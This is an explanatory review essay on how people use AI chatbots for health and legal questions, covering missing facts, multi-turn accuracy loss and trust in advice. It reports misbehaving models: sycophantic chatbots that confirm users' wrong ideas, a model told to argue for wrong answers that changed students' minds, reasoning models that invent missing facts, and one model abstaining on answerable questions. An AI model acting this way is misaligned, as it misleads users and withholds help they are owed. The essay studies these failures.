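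When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. In a simulation, a rule that weighed the person's confidence against the model's record on that question followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Telling everyone to trust chatbots more would therefore help only where the chatbot is strong.

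Some people are also better than others at working with a chatbot. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed benchmark data from 667 people who used the same two models on reasoning tasks. Their statistical method separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are distinct skills. People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it did better with the AI, but not on their own. Weaker problem-solvers gained the most from AI, although stronger ones still scored highest.

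### Earlier experiments and the wider evidence

Experiments on the same benchmark before ChatGPT had more encouraging results. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 342 online workers answer MMLU questions from a pool of 30, half of them with help from one of four models of the GPT-3 generation. Workers with help usually did better than both the model alone and people alone. They got 69% right with the best model and between 48% and 54% with the other three.

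The models that scored higher alone didn't always do better with users. On nutrition questions, the model with the lowest score alone tied for the best result with users. Lee and colleagues note that such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions, so a few answers could change the order. According to Chang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues scored the models with the letter-only method, so some of the advantage people had over the models may come from the scoring.

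As they went along, some workers in that study started including the answer options after getting vague replies. Others found that the older models did better when given the beginning of a sentence to complete than when asked a question. People's ratings of the models didn't always match their results, however. In a separate crossword task, people rated one model the most helpful on all five puzzles, but on one of them its users did worse than people using lower-rated models.

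*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) also found that people chatting with an unreliable model beat both the model and their own unaided scores on MMLU and a timed reading test. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Hard questions probably take more messages, so this doesn't show that longer conversations cause mistakes.

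People beat the weak models of 2022 but fell short of GPT-4o. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, offers a likely reason. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that only recommended an answer. The review compares results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is a positive uplift, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When the AI alone was better, this shortfall is an interaction gap.

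The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review shows both patterns with the same design. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

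GPT-4o's results in mathematics and physics fit this explanation well, but Llama's results on moral questions don't, because people were far better than the model on those questions and using it still didn't improve their scores. If the explanation is broadly right, interaction gaps should become more common as models overtake people on more tasks, even while uplift stays positive.

The same team has since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone. The first may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. Vaccaro and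 colleagues also found that online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. If that holds up, ChatBench and the Oxford trial, which both recruited through Prolific, may understate how much other people would gain.

The gap does not always appear, even with recent models. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with a chatbot that searched a set of documents, which they could also read themselves. The study used models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and with all three, people were more accurate than the chatbot alone. They were more accurate with the largest model than with the smallest, but their accuracy with the largest and the middle one did not differ significantly.

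Practice may also help if people find out whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants got this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't.

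## Why do chatbots often lack the facts they need?

About half of the first messages sampled in the Oxford trial left out something important, even though participants had the whole case on their screens. People asking about their own problems also have to decide which of the things they have noticed are worth mentioning.

### What people leave out

Some of the best evidence comes from courts, which see what people write without professional help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes a survey of US federal judges and court clerks about self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. Respondents commonly complained that filings omitted important facts or buried them in a long story. The paper also describes an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock online court portal. The laypeople were worse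 at reporting the legally important details, and sometimes included them without making their relevance clear. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though some laypeople did well and some lawyers did poorly.

No chatbot took part in that experiment, so the omissions can't be a reaction to talking to a machine. People also leave out details when they talk to chatbots. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of public chat logs which found that minor and severe underspecification were equally common. The paper attributes underspecification partly to a general habit of saying no more than seems necessary. That habit does little harm between people, because the listener can ask for missing details.

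Doctors and lawyers ask for the facts they need as part of their job. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time may have no medical history or test results. The doctor has to ask for them while avoiding pointless questions and tests. Similarly, a lawyer meeting a new client has to ask about dates and documents. The client doesn't need to know which fact decides the case, because the lawyer knows what to ask.

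### One headache, told twice

Suppose a student has a persistent headache. A clinician who has talked to her for five minutes might describe her to a chatbot like this: "Woman, 20, two weeks of dull headache with nausea and tiredness. Worst in the evenings at home, gone within a couple of hours of going out. Two housemates have the same symptoms. Old gas boiler, no carbon monoxide alarm." This is close to a textbook description of carbon monoxide poisoning, and the right advice is to get everyone out of the house and seek urgent medical help.

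The student writes: "I've had a headache for two weeks and feel a bit sick. I've got exams coming up. Is it stress, and is it ok to take ibuprofen every day?"

She doesn't mention her housemates' headaches because they don't seem to her like part of her own illness, and her housemates have exams too. A chatbot can answer both of her closed questions without looking for another cause, and the first question suggests the wrong cause. A few messages later she might add that she feels fine at the library, because she thinks this supports her theory about stress.

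Some invented numbers show how much the missing fact matters. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 students who send this message have carbon monoxide poisoning. Suppose also that 80% of those two, and 1% of the other 998, have housemates with the same symptoms and a headache that fades when they go out. Among the students who fit that description, the share with poisoning is

(2 × 0.80) ÷ (2 × 0.80 + 998 × 0.01) = 1.6 ÷ 11.58 ≈ 14%

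The missing fact raises the probability from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7. Without it, a reply about stress and painkillers is reasonable for nearly everyone who sends the message, but could be fatal for the other 1 in 500. A chatbot would be much more likely to spot those people if it asked whether anyone else at home was ill.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

Almost all the evidence on this question comes from simulated users or from prompts that researchers wrote or altered. It shows how models respond to incomplete input, but not how often real people give them such input or what people do with the reply.

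*MediQ* (2024), an early test, turned medical questions into interviews. One language model plays the patient and has the details of the case. The model being tested starts with only some of them and, after each reply, either asks another question or gives its answer. GPT-4 and Llama-3, which were among the best models of the time, struggled to collect the facts they needed. *ALFA* (2025) used the same set-up to check whether training could teach models to ask better questions.

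*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler skill called abstention, which means holding back when there isn't enough information for an answer. A chatbot can abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing or asking for it. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these are ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted.

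AbstentionBench tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each reply counted as abstention. The judge was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people. The models performed almost perfectly on one set of questions that nobody knows the answer to, but they almost never abstained on incomplete medical cases from MediQ. Size made hardly any difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as badly as the version with 8 billion.

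Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did even worse. The two that Kirichenko and colleagues examined most closely abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their working often contained doubts absent from the final answer, and they sometimes made up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because it rewards definite correct answers and probably includes few questions with key facts missing. In their tests, both kinds of model abstained more when given a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that described when to abstain.

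Newer models abstain much more readily, at least when a test offers them the option. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about satellite images and could always reply that the evidence was insufficient. For the twelve questions that lacked the necessary evidence, ten models gave that reply in at least 30 of 36 attempts (three per question), but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Some models also abstained when they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra did this in 38.8% of its attempts at answerable recognition questions, mostly without opening an image.

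A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily better at noticing missing information. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. Removing it raised those rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found something similar in open models. Adding an instruction that explicitly permitted abstention and restricted the reply format raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the stated confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% had almost no effect.

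These results matter for the student with the headache because her message doesn't offer "not enough information" as a possible reply. Tests that do offer it probably make current models look more careful than they are in an ordinary chat. The small demonstration by Hua and colleagues is consistent with this, since newer models usually gave advice before getting any answers.

Reasoning also remains a problem. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less when they reasoned more, and model size again made little difference. Training may be able to fix this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

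### What the developer didn't write down

Whether a chatbot asks questions also depends on its developer's instructions, which also have gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 requirements that a developer might have for three kinds of application, for example that a travel assistant should warn people about the weather. They then wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked whether GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met the omitted ones anyway.

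In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models met 83.6% of requirements when the prompt stated them and 59.5% when it didn't. When the developer moved to a newer version of the model, the rate at which it met a requirement was also about twice as likely to drop sharply if the requirement was unstated.

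The 41.1% reported by Yang and colleagues is how often models do what a developer wanted without being told, which is desirable. Lou and Shin misread it as the share of cases in which models silently make up facts that a user has omitted. Yang and colleagues consider unstated requirements a less serious problem for end users, but users can still suffer indirectly. For example, a developer may want a health chatbot to ask whether anyone else at home is ill if a headache might have a cause in the house. Models are worst at guessing conditional requirements like this one. Even if a chatbot happens to ask such questions by default, an update could change that without the developer noticing.

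### Facts that arrive one message at a time

Even when people supply all the facts, they may spread them over several messages. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of this by splitting up 600 tasks from existing benchmarks. One is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, then how many he wants, and finally how fast they melt.

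A model that answers before the last message will get three hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, which leaves him with 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. To reach it, the model has to drop its first answer and start again.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using GPT-4o-mini to play the user and reveal at most one piece of the task per message. Every model did worse on every task than when it got the whole task at once, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics problems, and from 93.0% to 46.0% on writing database queries. Splitting and rewording the tasks can't explain much of the drop, because models given all the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of their original performance. The scoring was also generous, because a model could get several tries and the conversation counted as a success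 as soon as one answer was right.

The models could still do the tasks on a good run. Their best results dropped by only 16%, while the spread between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. Long replies worsened the results because they contained more assumptions. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the problem appeared even when a task was split into just two messages.

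Losses in real conversations could be smaller, because few people give facts as strictly one at a time as the simulated user did. But Laban and colleagues expect them to be larger, because the simulated user eventually gave every fact and never changed its mind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation for the loss in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that models can handle long conversations but misjudge what the user wants, and they report a method that reduces the loss considerably.

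This weakness has shrunk, though not by much. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Models improved most on Python programming tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models on 627 of these tasks. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points when the task arrived in pieces, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, a little under a third less. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete tasks but still lost 16.4 points. Letting models look up documents doesn't solve the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models could retrieve text to answer questions, Llama-3.3-70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on complete questions but lost the whole lead when the questions came in pieces.

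Li and colleagues also checked whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes. It also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so some earlier replies were useful and deleting them all is a crude remedy.

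The closest test to a real medical conversation is *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank by about half. Some of the decline may reflect harder follow-up questions. The patients also weren't talking to these models, so they couldn't correct a reply based on a misunderstanding.

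Users can recover some of the loss by repeating themselves. When Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated every fact, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when it had the full task from the start. They also suggest asking the model to summarise everything so far and pasting the summary into a new chat. Restating facts would help the student if she had mentioned the library and her housemates in separate messages, but not if she had never mentioned them.

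### Typos, tone and leading questions

Two messages with the same facts can get different advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 invented cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways that shouldn't affect the medical advice, for example by adding typos or extra spaces, changing the patient's gender, or making the tone more anxious or more dramatic. They gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama-3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, then compared the models' advice on whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

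A model can give different advice when it gets the same text twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues counted only changes beyond that variation. On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7 out of 100 cases. Many of these changes were towards less care, and the models wrongly told patients to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at almost 6 points. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly told to manage at home.

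Typos had among the weakest effects, although Medical Economics put them in its headline, *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. They made the advice less consistent, but shifted it towards managing at home by only about 1 point, which wasn't statistically significant, and increased wrong advice to do so by under 2 points. Medical Economics also reports follow-up work by the same team in which changes of style and tone didn't affect human clinicians' judgement.

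In a second experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues altered 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, and had the models diagnose simulated patients in conversation. Accuracy fell by about 7 points, and typos lowered it almost as much as the other changes did. In both experiments, a program or a small language model made the alterations. A frightened person who writes dramatically may also include different facts, a possibility this design deliberately excludes. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current chatbots.

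A mistaken premise may do more harm than clumsy writing. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested exam-style cases with details removed or with someone's wrong opinion added. GPT-4o stayed fairly accurate when details were missing, but its accuracy dropped when the prompt confidently stated a wrong opinion. Gemini 1.5 Flash depended more on the patient's history. The paper recommends that GPT-4o users phrase opinions tentatively, as the student did when she asked whether her headache was stress. If she had written that it was definitely stress and asked only about ibuprofen, the chatbot would have had even less reason to ask about the house.

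## Why do people pass over right answers and accept wrong ones?

When a chatbot names the right answer, the user still has to recognise it. Many participants in the Oxford trial saw a relevant condition but didn't name it. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-trust (following wrong advice) and under-trust (rejecting right advice).

### Several possible answers and no ranking

The chatbots in the Oxford study suggested more than two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and participants chose among them only slightly better than chance. Suppose the student with the two-week headache gets a reply that does mention carbon monoxide, but as the fourth possible cause, after stress, eye strain and dehydration. That order is correct if the causes are listed from most to least likely. But she needs to know which cause to rule out first, and that depends on how dangerous each one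 is as well as how likely. A list alone leaves her to judge that herself, and she already suspects stress, the first cause on it.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Testing it directly would mean giving some people a ranked list and others the same conditions in no particular order, and the Oxford trial didn't do this.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how people treat a single suggestion. In the study, 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses. A scripted AI voice then recommended a diagnosis. When it contradicted their choice, people switched 45.7% of the time, and their confidence barely changed. When it agreed, they almost never switched, and they became more confident. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the results can't show whether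 switching helped. But if people often keep their first guess after one clear recommendation against it, they will probably also keep it when shown a list that includes it.

### Wording that sounds expert

People who can't check advice against their own knowledge may judge it by how it reads. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK to compare legal advice from ChatGPT-4o with advice from three specialist lawyers. The advice covered 18 short cases on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on a public legal forum.

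In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the chatbot and nine from lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice in each answer. Half saw the source of each answer. The second experiment repeated the version in which the source was hidden.

| Average willingness to act (1 to 9) | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
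|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by half a point or less, but the difference was not significant when they knew the source. They were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice.

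In the third experiment, another 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer or a chatbot. They did slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.59. This is the probability that someone gives a randomly chosen lawyer's text a more lawyer-like rating than a randomly chosen chatbot text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The chatbot's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a readability scale where 60 means "very difficult", while the lawyers' answers averaged 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they didn't test this. The chatbot's confident tone could also explain the preference, since lawyers tend to hedge. The lawyers were also unpaid and writing one-paragraph summaries, which they rarely do for clients.

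Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the preference for the chatbot wasn't necessarily a mistake. In one worrying published example, though, a homeowner writes that the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. The chatbot cites two Acts of Parliament and recommends doing what the council says. The lawyer explains that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that those rules don't restrict colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Each participant saw only one of these answers, and nothing in the chatbot's answer indicates that a lawyer might disagree.

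In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took patients' questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople then rated a mixture of the doctors' and AI answers without knowing which were which.

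| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. They rated high-accuracy AI answers only slightly better than low-accuracy ones, and their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three types of answer. In a separate experiment, people guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time.

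"Low accuracy" is a broad category, however. An answer could fall into it if three of the four physicians said "maybe" when judging its accuracy and none said "no". These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been as accurate as the doctors', and laypeople's trust in them may have been less misplaced than the paper's title implies.

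*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its questions have clear right answers. Psychology students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In one experiment with 420 students, the last discussion was always about a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model argued for the wrong answer and changed the student's mind 42% of the time. When students saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer, 17% switched.

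The argument therefore persuaded many people who would not have accepted the answer alone. Ordinary chatbots aren't told to mislead anyone, so 42% is not an estimate of what happens in daily use. But when a chatbot gets an answer wrong by mistake, it can argue for that answer just as fluently.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also become too suspicious. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the idea of algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake then trust it less than its overall record justifies. One visible error could lead someone to dismiss good advice later in the same conversation. The Oxford participant who got an Australian emergency number could easily spot that mistake, but a missed diagnosis would have been much harder to notice.

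Jones and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's track record matters. In their first two experiments, students had five conversations with the model, which argued for the right answer in all, half, or none of the first four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's first answer to a question they had been unsure about. Students learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but never in the second.

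| Model's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its fifth answer, right answers shown | Adopted its fifth answer, right answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who saw the right answers trusted the unreliable model less, but most still followed it after it had been wrong four times out of four. These students had been unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% might have switched by chance. In the later experiment, where students had been confident and correct, the model's mistakes had more effect. Among students shown the right answers, 67% abandoned their own answer when the model had always been right, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record again made no significant difference.

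This is weaker than the strongest version of algorithm aversion, in which a single mistake ruins trust, although no group saw exactly one mistake. Trust in the chatbot began high and fell only when students saw evidence against it. In a fourth experiment, students followed the model's advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% for a human adviser.

People develop this kind of distrust only if they find out about mistakes. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor may recover whatever they decide and never learn that the advice was wrong, and someone who asks about a lease may not find out for months. The students who received no feedback are the better comparison for such questions. They followed a model that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right.

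### Chatbots that agree with the user

Language models tend to agree with users even when criticism would be more useful. This is called sycophancy. If a user's first idea is wrong, a sycophantic chatbot can make the user more confident in it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Each person stated a guess and how sure they were of it, received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and tried again, for three rounds in all.

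Among people given random sequences that fitted the true rule, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions about which examples to choose. The rate was similar, at 8.4%, with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by 56.8 points with random sequences and rose by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot. The confidence comparison is less exact because more people in the random group dropped out before their final rating, but the difference is large.

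Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would be misled in this way. Suppose someone thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. If sequences came up at random, 8-10-12 might be ten times as likely under the first rule, because that rule allows far fewer sequences. Multiplying the odds by ten for each such example gives

1:1 → 10:1 → 100:1

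After two examples, the person is 99% sure of the wrong rule. But the chatbot chose those sequences to match the person's guess and would have offered them under either rule, so they are not evidence for the narrower one. The examples were all correct, but the chatbot never gave one, such as 2-8-14, that would have exposed the mistake.

Similar effects appear in personal advice, where more is at stake than in a number puzzle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, one using invented disputes and one in which people discussed their own. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), an agreeable AI made people surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

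Users often don't notice when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning debugged programs with two chatbots, one designed to go along with their misconceptions and the other to correct them. With the agreeable chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse on the task. Yet they rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The sample is small, but every student used both chatbots, which makes the comparison fairer.

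Standard benchmarks can completely miss a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with no special instructions and three with instructions that ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even at the cost of accuracy. All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version.

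Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the model without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). This may be because it sounded colder, since the instructions changed its tone as well as how much it agreed with people. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the quality of their emails didn't differ significantly between versions either. Agreement therefore doesn't always change what people think or produce, but a developer who relies on user ratings could favor the less accurate chatbot.

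### What people say they do with the advice

Experiments give people advice on other people's problems, so they don't directly show what people do with advice about their own. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online about how they look for health information. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for this, 48.4% said they had followed the advice and 19.4% said they had cross-checked it. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

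The sample is very small. The percentages correspond to 30 and 12 people, and given random variation alone, the true figures could be roughly 36% to 61% for following the advice and 11% to 31% for checking it. The respondents were also online crowd workers describing their own behaviour from memory.

People who use chatbots this way often describe them as helpful. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 users in China, who said they used AI to judge how serious their symptoms were, prepare questions for a doctor and understand the diagnosis afterwards. In a survey of another 546 users, those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also felt better able to judge their symptoms. Some of the help may be real, particularly when a doctor makes the diagnosis. But the survey measured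 only how well people thought they had judged their symptoms, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users can make them more confident without improving their judgement.

### Following right advice more often than wrong advice

Knowing that 48% of people followed a chatbot's advice isn't enough to tell whether they trusted it too much or too little, because that depends on which advice was right. The table shows two invented groups using a chatbot that is right 75% of the time.

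| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 70% | 90% |
| Follows wrong advice | 70% | 10% |
| Follows advice overall | 70% | 70% |
| Relies appropriately | 60% | 90% |

Both groups follow the chatbot equally often, but only group B can tell good advice from bad. Group A would do better by following all the advice, which would be appropriate 75% of the time. Its figures could also come from a population in which 70% of people always follow the chatbot and 30% never do. That population would include both over-trust, because some people accept every mistake, and under-trust, because the rest reject every right answer. Making everyone more trusting would help the people who never follow the chatbot, but it wouldn't protect the others from its mistakes.

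For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. People could check the answers anywhere they liked. Some checked every time because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never saw a need to check. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer in front of them.

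The figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are close to those of group A. The AI was right in 75% of trials. People rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, and were right to follow or reject the advice in about 64% of trials.

Experts can do better than laypeople at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Physicians adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer only 35.4% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

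Even these physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one source backed it. When the AI could have corrected a wrong answer, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw such support, compared with 34.0% otherwise. But they also gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 2 of 25 without it. The case counts for wrong AI answers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random.

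Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its answers. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback, the students reported that the always-wrong model had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they followed both models' final answers equally often.

The students were better at telling right advice from wrong when they had been sure of their own answer beforehand. In their first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, they adopted 84% of the right answers the model argued for and 57% of the wrong ones. In the last conversation of the first experiment, about a question they had been unsure of, they adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, not a significant difference. Laypeople usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and on those questions the students showed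 no ability to tell good advice from bad.

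## What happens when people without lawyers use AI?

Unlike most experiments, court records show what people did and how their cases ended. In the United States, many more people have sued without a lawyer since chatbots became widely available, and complaints that look AI-written have fared somewhat worse than others. The reason is hard to establish because the records don't show who used AI.

### More lawsuits and more dismissals

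Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts in the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. In the last quarter of the data, they filed 22.30%. The average number of cases they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3%.

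The self-represented share had been almost flat for years. After ChatGPT came out, it climbed by about three percentage points a year with no sudden jump, as it might if people were gradually taking up a new tool. It rose most in civil rights cases and in a broad category of claims under other federal laws, barely changed in intellectual property cases, and fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

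To look for AI writing, Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) by self-represented plaintiffs in the two fastest-growing categories. AI-written text tends to have sentences of more even length, more of the words that chatbots overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on each of these three features and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

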